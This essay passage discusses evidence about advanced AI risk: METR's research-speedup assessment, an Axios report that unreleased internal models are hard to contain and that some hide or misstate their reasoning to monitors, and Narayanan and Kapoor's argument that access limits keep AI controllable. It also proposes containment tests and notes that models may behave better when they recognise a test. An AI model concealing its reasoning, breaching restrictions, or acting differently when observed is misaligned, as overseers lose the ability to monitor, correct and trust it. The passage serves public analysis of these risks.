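METR's assessment supports the claim that AI is speeding up research, though only at one company and on well-defined tasks. Assuming that such systems could defeat determined human opponents over months goes much further beyond the evidence, because agents have so far done worse on messy work than on tasks with clear answers. Christiano has long experience in the field, but his percentages are judgements that nobody can calculate from data. Even so, a risk far below 10 per cent would be serious if the result were permanent.

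### Models that developers keep to themselves

Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Mills (2026) attributes this to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates in the Axios report *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They say the models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models reportedly hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Staff disagree about whether the problem is fixable, and some want the companies to stop training new models.

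An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic had already delayed the initial training of one recent model to improve security. The sources are anonymous and Mills gives no failure rates, so it is hard to judge how often the controls fail. There is better evidence that the companies have much stronger unreleased models, since such models helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and found the weaknesses in cryptography.

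Withholding a model delays its effects on the public, because a drug company or a school cannot benefit from a model it cannot use. The developer faces little delay, since its own researchers can start using the model as soon as it works. Suppose a company used to release each model three months after finishing it, but now waits a year while progress runs at twice the old pace. The public is then behind by the equivalent of two years of progress at the old pace, instead of three months.

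Keeping a model internal prevents outsiders from misusing it, unless they steal it. But it does little to prevent accidents during the company's own research, and it means fewer independent people can find the model's faults. Some insiders favour a compromise in which the most capable models stay inside the companies and outsiders use them through products for particular fields, such as science or mathematics.

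### Whether limits on access are enough

Narayanan and Kapoor reply to such fears in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it, and that many limits on its power lie outside the system. An AI cannot remove those limits just by improving its own design. For example, an agent can't move money unless the bank gives it access to an account, however clever the agent is.

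Their case on safety is independent of slow adoption. They argue that people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". One can therefore accept their view of the economy and reject their view of safety, or the reverse. They also concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

Internal use weakens the first part of their reply, because an agent that edits training code and runs experiments is already deployed, even if nobody outside the company can buy it. Waiting for deployment therefore gives the public no extra time. The point about access is stronger. In the example with 1,000 users, cutting the number to ten reduced the risk from 63 to 1 per cent. But an agent doing AI research needs access to code and chips, and each permission that makes it more useful also gives it more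 opportunity to do harm.

Containment tests would be the most direct evidence. Developers could place successive models in the same restricted environment, reward them for a task that is easier to complete by breaking the rules, and let outsiders count the breaches. A rise in breaches with ability, despite better controls, would support Christiano, while stronger models breaching no more often than weaker ones would support Narayanan and Kapoor. Developers would have to hide the tests' purpose well, because a model that recognised a test might behave better than usual.

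Repeating METR's assessment at several companies, with fewer redactions, would show whether outside limits hold back AI research. If the pace of research levelled off near twice the old rate because of scarce chips or slow human decisions, that would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but a rise to four or eight times the old rate would count heavily against it. Narayanan and Kapoor also plan to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares agents on benchmarks, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields. If agents gain those abilities and the fields change little for years, that would show that barriers outside the technology are real.
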